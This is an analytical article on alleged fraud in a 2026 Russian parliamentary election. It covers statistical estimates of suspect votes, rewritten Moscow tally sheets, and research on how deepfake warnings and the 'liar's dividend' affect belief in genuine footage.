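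### The official result and the lower estimates

According to the preliminary results, United Russia won 58 percent of the party-list vote. The Communists came second with 14 percent, followed by the LDPR with 9, New People with 8 and A Just Russia with 5. United Russia was on course for 355 of the 450 seats, up from 324 in 2021, which would be the largest group in its history. The commission planned to announce the final results on 25 September.

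The Supreme Court had struck Yabloko's federal list off the ballot on 10 August, removing the only party there that openly opposed the war. Russian Election Monitor adds that the number of party lists had fallen by 27 percent since 2021 and the number of candidates in single-member districts by 25 percent.

The independent outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated that United Russia would have had 34 percent of the vote without manipulation. *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, which Khairutdinov (2026) wrote with Rina Nikolaeva for the independent investigative outlet IStories, put the figure at 35 percent and classed about 18.4 million of the party's 30 million paper votes as suspect.

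Both used a method associated with Sergei Shpilkin, a physicist who began analysing Russian election statistics in 2007. The American diplomat John Brady Kiesling had earlier studied how candidates' votes varied with turnout, according to Meduza (2026). The method relies on the fact that stuffing ballots for a party raises both its share of the vote and the recorded turnout. If an official adds 300 ballots for one party, it looks as if 300 more people voted.

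### How IStories got to 18.4 million

The calculation runs as follows:

1. **Collect the results from each station.** Khairutdinov and Nikolaeva used data that the analyst Petr Zhizhin had gathered from the commission's website by the evening of 21 September, when it covered 94 percent of the count. Complete results were still missing for Bashkortostan, which has 3 million voters, for Leningrad and Smolensk regions, and for the occupied parts of Ukraine other than Crimea.
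2. **Leave out votes that the method cannot handle.** In Moscow, about 80 percent of voters had voted online, and the commission published those results without dividing them by polling station. The analysis excludes the whole city, along with the online votes from 32 other regions.
3. **Plot turnout against United Russia's share.** Each station is one dot. Stations with ordinary results should form a compact cloud, while stuffed ones stretch away from it towards high turnout and high support, like the tail of a comet. In 2026 the cloud lay at around 35 percent for United Russia, and most stations were in the tail.
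4. **Choose a benchmark.** At stations with a turnout of 20 to 29 percent, United Russia's share did not yet rise with turnout. Khairutdinov and Nikolaeva took the ratio between the parties' votes there as the honest one.
5. **Apply it everywhere else.** The other parties' votes and the benchmark ratio give the number of votes United Russia should have had. Anything above that is suspect.

The number of suspect votes is U − k × O, where U is United Russia's official vote, O is the vote for all other parties, and k is the ratio of U to O in the benchmark stations.

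In an invented example, a station with 1,000 registered voters reports 550 votes for United Russia and 150 for everyone else. A benchmark share of 35 percent means 35 votes for United Russia to every 65 for the others, so k is about 0.54. Multiplying the 150 other votes by k gives an estimate of about 81 genuine votes for United Russia, which leaves 469 suspect. Without those 469 votes, turnout falls from 70 percent to 23 percent.

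The national figures are consistent in the same way. Subtracting the 18.4 million suspect votes from United Russia's 30 million leaves 11.6 million. If those are 35 percent of the total without the suspect votes, the other parties had about 21.5 million. Adding the suspect votes back gives United Russia 30 million out of 51.5 million, or 58 percent, which matches the official share.

The answer depends heavily on the benchmark. Keeping the other parties' 21.5 million votes fixed and changing only United Russia's assumed honest share gives these results:

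| Assumed honest share | Genuine votes for United Russia | Suspect votes |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 11.6 million | 18.4 million |
| 40 percent | 14.4 million | 15.6 million |
| 45 percent | 17.6 million | 12.4 million |
| 50 percent | 21.5 million | 8.5 million |

Even if the honest share were 50 percent, millions of votes would be unexplained. But the estimates of 8.5 and 18.4 million are far apart, so the exact number is less certain than the conclusion that something was badly wrong.

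### What the method can get wrong

The method assumes that United Russia's share of genuine votes does not depend on turnout. But villages may have both higher turnout and more support for the party than cities, in which case the calculation would count some genuine votes as suspect.

Coercion has a similar effect. If a factory manager sends 200 workers to vote and most of them choose United Russia, turnout and the party's share both rise, but real people cast every ballot. Meduza attributes the inflated turnout to both ballot stuffing and the authorities' heavy use of state resources. Some of the 18.4 million votes may therefore have been cast under pressure rather than fabricated.

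The method also gives the wrong count when officials move votes from one party to another. If 105 people at a station voted for United Russia and 195 for other parties, and an official moves 100 votes to United Russia, the recorded totals become 205 and 95. The formula then gives about 51 expected votes for United Russia and 154 suspect ones, although the official moved 100. Moving votes doesn't change turnout, so a station in the 20 to 29 percent turnout range stays there and also distorts the benchmark.

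Leonid Volkov, who heads political projects at Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, raised a more basic objection. He said the method works when there is a clear core of demonstrably honest stations and relatively few dishonest ones. IStories found most stations in the comet's tail, which is close to the situation that worried him. If an official invents a station's entire result, the other parties' totals are also false and can't be used to work out United Russia's real vote.

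Volkov's objection does little to help the commission's case, because if fraud also inflated United Russia's share in the supposedly honest stations, the party's true result would be below 35 percent. By contrast, the arguments about villages and coerced workers suggest that the number of votes cast by real people was higher.

The election analyst Boris Ovchinnikov agreed with the IStories estimate, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's figure is almost identical. Because the two outlets applied the same method to the same official returns, their agreement makes an arithmetic mistake less likely but does not test the assumptions they share.

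### Rewritten tally sheets in Moscow

Ivan Shukshin, an election analyst who calls Shpilkin his teacher, chose not to use the method because it was designed to find ballot stuffing. In *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, Shukshin (2026) puts the range of estimates at 9 to 18 million votes and attributes the spread to incomplete data and differing methods.

His own evidence comes from Moscow, which the IStories calculation leaves out. He writes that about one in twenty sets of results there showed signs of manipulation. He found 73 cases in which the published data had changed. In all of them, somebody had switched votes from one party to another, and none involved ballot stuffing.

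The clearest example is station 2700, in the west of the city, where a commission member had to "fight" to get a copy of the tally sheet. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) gives both versions:

| Party | First tally sheet | Commission's system |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 21.5 percent | 86.8 percent |
| Communist Party | 28.2 percent | 2.5 percent |
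| New People | 29.5 percent | 2 percent |

A clerical error is unlikely to explain a change that quadrupled one party's share and almost wiped out its two main rivals, although commissions do sometimes correct mistakes. Shukshin also pointed out that the sheet went into the state election system on the night of 20 to 21 September but appeared on the commission's website only on the afternoon of the 22nd. He said that publishing a sheet takes five minutes, and that territorial commissions in several districts were accepting revised ones.

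The first sheet might be forged, since a paper form is easier to forge than a video. Other members of the precinct commission could confirm their signatures, and any second copy should show the same numbers.

Ovchinnikov thought the rewriting in Moscow was a second layer of fraud. He said people had already moved other parties' ballots onto United Russia's pile during the count. He was certain that virtually all sheets showing turnout above 75 to 85 percent, but below 100, had no connection with the ballots. As evidence, he cited identical percentages at different stations under the same territorial commission. According to Caucasian Knot's *Analysts reported mass fabrications in the State Duma elections*, Shukshin similarly believed that officials had fabricated turnout figures in several districts of North Ossetia, in the North Caucasus.

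Counting voters on film, as volunteers did in 2018, would not detect this kind of fraud. If 500 people vote and officials record 500 ballots, the totals match no matter which party gets the votes. Video of the count would help only if it showed the piles clearly, and it still would not show what someone later typed into the system. The best evidence is a copy of the original sheet, but a commission member or observer has to be persistent enough to get one.

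IStories published an investigation of GAS Vybory 2.0, the new state system for handling election data, on 17 September, shortly before the vote. Pamfilova warned about intruders altering live video the same day. The investigation found that the system allowed people to tamper with results, falsify voter rolls and upload unverified results from online voting. This was the system's first federal election.

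Shukshin thinks officials also falsified votes for A Just Russia, a small nationalist party, because the Kremlin wanted to keep the political landscape as it was. Meduza likewise reports that officials had to add votes to A Just Russia's total at the last minute because the fraud for United Russia had nearly pushed it out of the Duma. A Just Russia finished with about 5 percent, the minimum needed to enter the Duma.

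### The commission's position

The commission responded that there had been no serious violations. According to Meduza, Putin received similar reports of almost no irregularities and the highest turnout since 2011. These overall assessments do not address the ratio of votes at low-turnout stations or the two versions of the sheet from station 2700.

Officials did act on individual cases, sometimes within a day. They threw out a total of 659 ballots in Yakutsk and Oryol, while the lowest estimate that Shukshin mentions is 9 million suspect votes. Annulling a ballot box can address an incident that somebody has noticed, but it doesn't correct a false total that nobody at the station could challenge.

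The commission's rules require polling-station video to be kept for one year, so recordings of the night at station 2059 and of the count at station 2700 should still exist if the cameras were working. Releasing them with the original tally sheets would let outsiders check both allegations.

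## How deepfake warnings affect belief in real footage

Even if the commission released its recordings of the disputed night in Krasnodar and the disputed count in Moscow, people would still have to decide whether to believe them. In an American experiment in 2020, a short warning about deepfakes raised from 24 to 35 percent the share of viewers who thought a genuine video of a politician was fake. Pamfilova's warnings may have had a similar effect on Russians, though nobody appears to have measured it.

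### Preparation or a ready excuse

On a charitable reading, Pamfilova was doing her job by preparing the public for fakes. A false clip does the most harm when people have to act before anyone can check it. If a false video keeps someone from voting, a correction after the polls close comes too late. *Deep Fakes*, a 2018 paper by the American law professors Chesney and Citron, calls such moments "decisional chokepoints" and gives elections as an example.

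False messages about the vote did circulate. On 18 September Vesti reported on a fake appeal to come to a military enlistment office for the elections, which could easily frighten people in a country at war. Nothing in the headline suggests AI was involved. The St Petersburg commission's joke deepfake also fits this reading.

On a more suspicious reading, the warning gives officials a ready way to dismiss genuine footage of fraud as fake. No named critic seems to have argued this about Pamfilova, so it remains a hypothesis. The closest is Meduza's report on the Telegram channel Voyna s Feykami, which told voters to rely only on official sources.

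Pamfilova may have meant her warning as honest advice and still have given an excuse to a precinct official she would have dismissed herself.

Pamfilova also warned that live polling-station video could itself be false, which goes further than the usual advice to distrust anonymous clips and look for the original source. In 2018, a copy of the live video from a polling station was about the best evidence of ballot stuffing anyone could have. But an official who dismissed footage by claiming that the live video had been replaced would be admitting that someone had broken into the commission's own network.

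### The original argument

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that fakes exist. They argue that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public", since a liar can't blame a deepfake if people have never heard of them.

*Deep Fakes* also describes a less familiar trick, in which the accused produces an altered recording that contradicts the accusation. Chesney and Citron think this is risky, but less so where nobody else has the technical means to expose the forgery. Russian polling stations have come close to that situation since 2021, because outsiders cannot open the official archive. If the commission answered a leaked clip with a different version of the same hour, the public would have no third video to check them against. There is no sign that the commission has done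 this.

For an election official to collect the dividend in the ordinary way, four things have to happen:

1. People learn that convincing fakes are common.
2. The official calls real evidence fake.
3. Enough people believe the official.
4. The official escapes a cost, such as losing a job or seeing the station's result annulled.

### People learn that fakes are common

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites an eight-country survey in which 84 percent of respondents worried about AI-made fakes.

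Actual exposure seems to be much lower. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, studied 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit with an automatic detector, which flagged 5.9 percent of the election-related images as deepfakes. Most of these were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones accounted for 0.1 percent of all views on X. The detector will have made some mistakes, and image generators have improved since. Still, a Canadian voter who assumed that most election images were fake would have greatly overestimated the share.

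Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the effect of warning people about deepfakes. For their first experiment, they hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants watched either the real recording or a deepfake of it. Half saw a message above the video saying that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that a computer could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

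Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the warning seems to have made people doubt both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney, and 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican. They watched genuine footage from 2002 in which Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the average by 0.26 points. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

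Ternovski and colleagues placed the warning directly above the video and questioned participants soon afterwards. A Russian voter could have heard Pamfilova on Thursday and seen a disputed clip on Sunday. By then the doubt might have faded, or repetition in the news might have strengthened it, and the study does not establish which. The researchers used online volunteers who were not a representative sample of Americans, and they caution that their result applies to alarmist messages, not all information about deepfakes. Pamfilova's message was alarmist because she described a danger without explaining how to recognise it.

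The effect was nearly three times as large for the unknown politician as for Romney. An election worker in a blurry clip is also a stranger to most viewers, which may make the clip easier to doubt. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### The official calls real evidence fake

Politicians have dismissed unwelcome photos and videos as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who spoke of "fake photos" when questioned about police violence in Catalonia in 2017. In September 2025, Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated that it was real. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites the Associated Press story about Trump's claim.

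An official can also reject genuine footage in good faith. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

No known case from the 2026 Russian vote fits this step, since officials accepted the Crimea footage and there is no report of anyone calling the Krasnodar footage a deepfake. Vesti reported that Pamfilova did use the word "fakes" on 20 September, but for messages claiming that observers were being kept out of polling stations on a large scale. She said that certain parties and candidates had tried to spread these messages, that the claims had not been confirmed, and that the commission had received almost no complaints.

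Pamfilova may have been right about the scale. But an unconfirmed report is not necessarily false, and observers who distrust the commission may well complain to someone else. She was also talking about reports rather than footage, which matters because the experiments suggest that a written accusation is easier to deny than a video.

### Enough people believe the official

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a report of a real embarrassing remark by one of four politicians who were no longer active. The reports were in text or, in two of the experiments, on video. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another, the politician blamed political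 opponents.

Both versions of the reply worked against text. Compared with silence, they raised support for the politician modestly, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people opposed the politician without a reply, and 32 to 34 percent did with one.

The denials mostly failed against video. The reply about uncertainty had no significant effect in either video experiment. Blaming opponents had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. This was the only one of the four comparisons to show a liar's dividend, and it may have been due to chance or to partisan feeling after the election. The excuse may also have become more believable as the public learned about deepfakes, which would fit Chesney and Citron's argument better. The share of people who had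 never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two experiments.

A denial that mentions misinformation may not work much better than a plain "I never said that." Schiff and colleagues compared the two in a separate experiment with 2,996 people, again using text, and found no significant difference.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reached a different result for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in a German sample, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with the allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership and the video on scales from 1 to 7:

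| Politician and reply | Leadership rating | Belief that the video was manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Dade Phelan, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Robin Comey, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Robin Comey, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

A score of 4 on the manipulation scale means undecided. The false claim led people, on average, to lean towards thinking Phelan's video was manipulated, but only left them unsure about Comey's.

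The comparison with an apology is a problem because someone who apologises has admitted to being drunk at work. The gap in leadership ratings may therefore reflect the harm done by apologising rather than a benefit from lying. Grohmann and colleagues' figures support this reading. The deepfake claim's total effect on leadership ratings was 1.22 points, and only 0.20 of those, about a sixth, came through the belief that the video was manipulated.

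The experiment therefore does not overturn the earlier result, which came from comparing a denial with silence, but it does show that a false claim can change how people judge a genuine video. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which would have made those videos harder to deny. A leaked clip from a polling station would be new to almost everyone, so it might be easier to deny.

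None of these experiments took place in Russia or under an authoritarian government. The nearest evidence comes from Sudan, where the army controls the government and is fighting a civil war. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a genuine leaked recording of himself and two others was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4 percent expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9 percent expressed belief in it.

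Some of Ardol's critics pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now. Others said only that Ardol had a bad reputation. Mohamed also looked at comments on a recording of Sudan's army chief that really was fake. Most commenters distrusted that too, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave had to do with AI. More often they objected to the person who posted it.

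This was not an experiment. People who reply to a politician on X are an unrepresentative group, the most-liked replies are even less representative, and both recordings were audio only. But it is a useful counterexample to the idea that a deepfake denial always works where institutions are weak.

### The official escapes a cost

The experiments provide the least evidence about this step. They measured what people thought of a politician, and no politician in them risked losing a job or an election.

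Election officials are in a different position because voters do not choose them. Higher commissions decide whether to dismiss a precinct chair or cancel a result, and investigators decide whether to open a case. A chair accused of ballot stuffing may need to persuade only a few people, so public belief could matter very little.

Those few people are also the hardest to fool, since they can compare the clip with the official recording on the service portal. If the recording is intact, they would accept the deepfake excuse only if they wanted to. The claim would then mainly give them something to tell the public while they let the result stand.

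### What carries over to Russia

A warning probably makes Russians doubt videos too. Nothing about that reaction seems especially American, although its size could be quite different.

State control of television could make the effect of deepfake warnings larger. Ternovski and colleagues showed participants a one-paragraph warning with no news source, whereas Russian state outlets can repeat a warning for days and decide whether their viewers see the disputed clip. Chesney and Citron expect authoritarian leaders to benefit when truth becomes a matter of opinion, because power then goes to those whose opinions are most prominent. But viewers who never see the clip don't need to be persuaded that it is fake, so the denial matters mostly for people who get their news online.

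People who already distrust an official are less likely to believe the official's claim that a video is fake. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in 2020, in which people tended to doubt a scandal if it made their own party look bad, whatever the evidence. If Russians behave similarly, someone who already thinks the elections are rigged will react to a deepfake denial much as Ardol's critics did, and a loyal United Russia voter may reject a damaging clip even without a denial. The denial would then mainly influence people with no firm view, and none of these studies can show how many Russians that is.

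A general loss of trust in video would also hurt the commission, which relies on its own recordings to expose fakes. A voter who has learned that people can alter polling-station video has reason to doubt those recordings too.

The biggest difference is access to footage. When Schiff and colleagues followed a false denial with a fact-check, the politician's small gain in support disappeared. Fact-checkers need evidence to check a denial against, and in 2026 independent fact-checkers could not open the official recordings.

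With the webcasts closed, an accusation that volunteers could once have supported with video may now rest on one observer's written account. Schiff and colleagues found that denials work specifically against written accounts, so losing the video probably helps an official who wants to escape blame more than any warning about deepfakes does.

### Warning people or teaching them to check

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five ways of teaching 1,200 Americans to recognise fake images: written tips on common flaws, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. Participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved their ability to recognise fakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images.

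That is a much better result than a general warning achieves, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people look at 1,000 election images, of which 59 are fake, as in Canada. Assume that a general warning makes them 10 points more likely to reject any image, which is close to the rise Ternovski and colleagues found for the Romney video:

| Approach | Extra fakes rejected | Extra real images rejected |
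|---|---|---|
| General warning | 6 | 94 |
| Best result from teaching | 8 | About 0 |

If believing a fake is as bad as doubting a real picture, a warning of this sort does more good than harm only when more than half of the images are fake. At Canada's share of 5.9 percent, believing a fake would have to be about 16 times as bad as doubting a real picture for the warning to do more good than harm. The share of fakes among clips of supposed ballot stuffing could be far higher, which would strengthen the case for a warning, but nobody has published that share for Russia.

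Geissler and colleagues describe earlier studies in which tips helped people recognise fake images but made them worse at recognising real ones. There is less evidence on video. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot AI-generated video and audio of politicians.

Advice to look for visible flaws, such as the wrong number of fingers, also goes out of date. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports that viewers' behaviour, brain activity and eye movements did not reliably distinguish real videos from fakes. For the better fakes of people they already knew, accuracy was about 23 percent. Those viewers had to judge who was on screen, not whether the video was real, so trained people looking for fakes might do better.

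It makes more sense to check where a clip came from. Geissler and colleagues note that methods such as reverse image search can work but take time and effort, and most voters will not bother. A journalist or party lawyer might, and for a clip from a polling station, they can ask for the station's number and the date, compare the room with other pictures of it, and find a commission member or observer who was there.

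The most useful check, which only the commission can offer, is to publish its own recording of the same room and hour next to any disputed clip, with a camera signature if one exists. Pamfilova could have promised this on 17 September, including for clips that embarrassed her own officials. That would have made it much harder for those officials to use her warning as an excuse.
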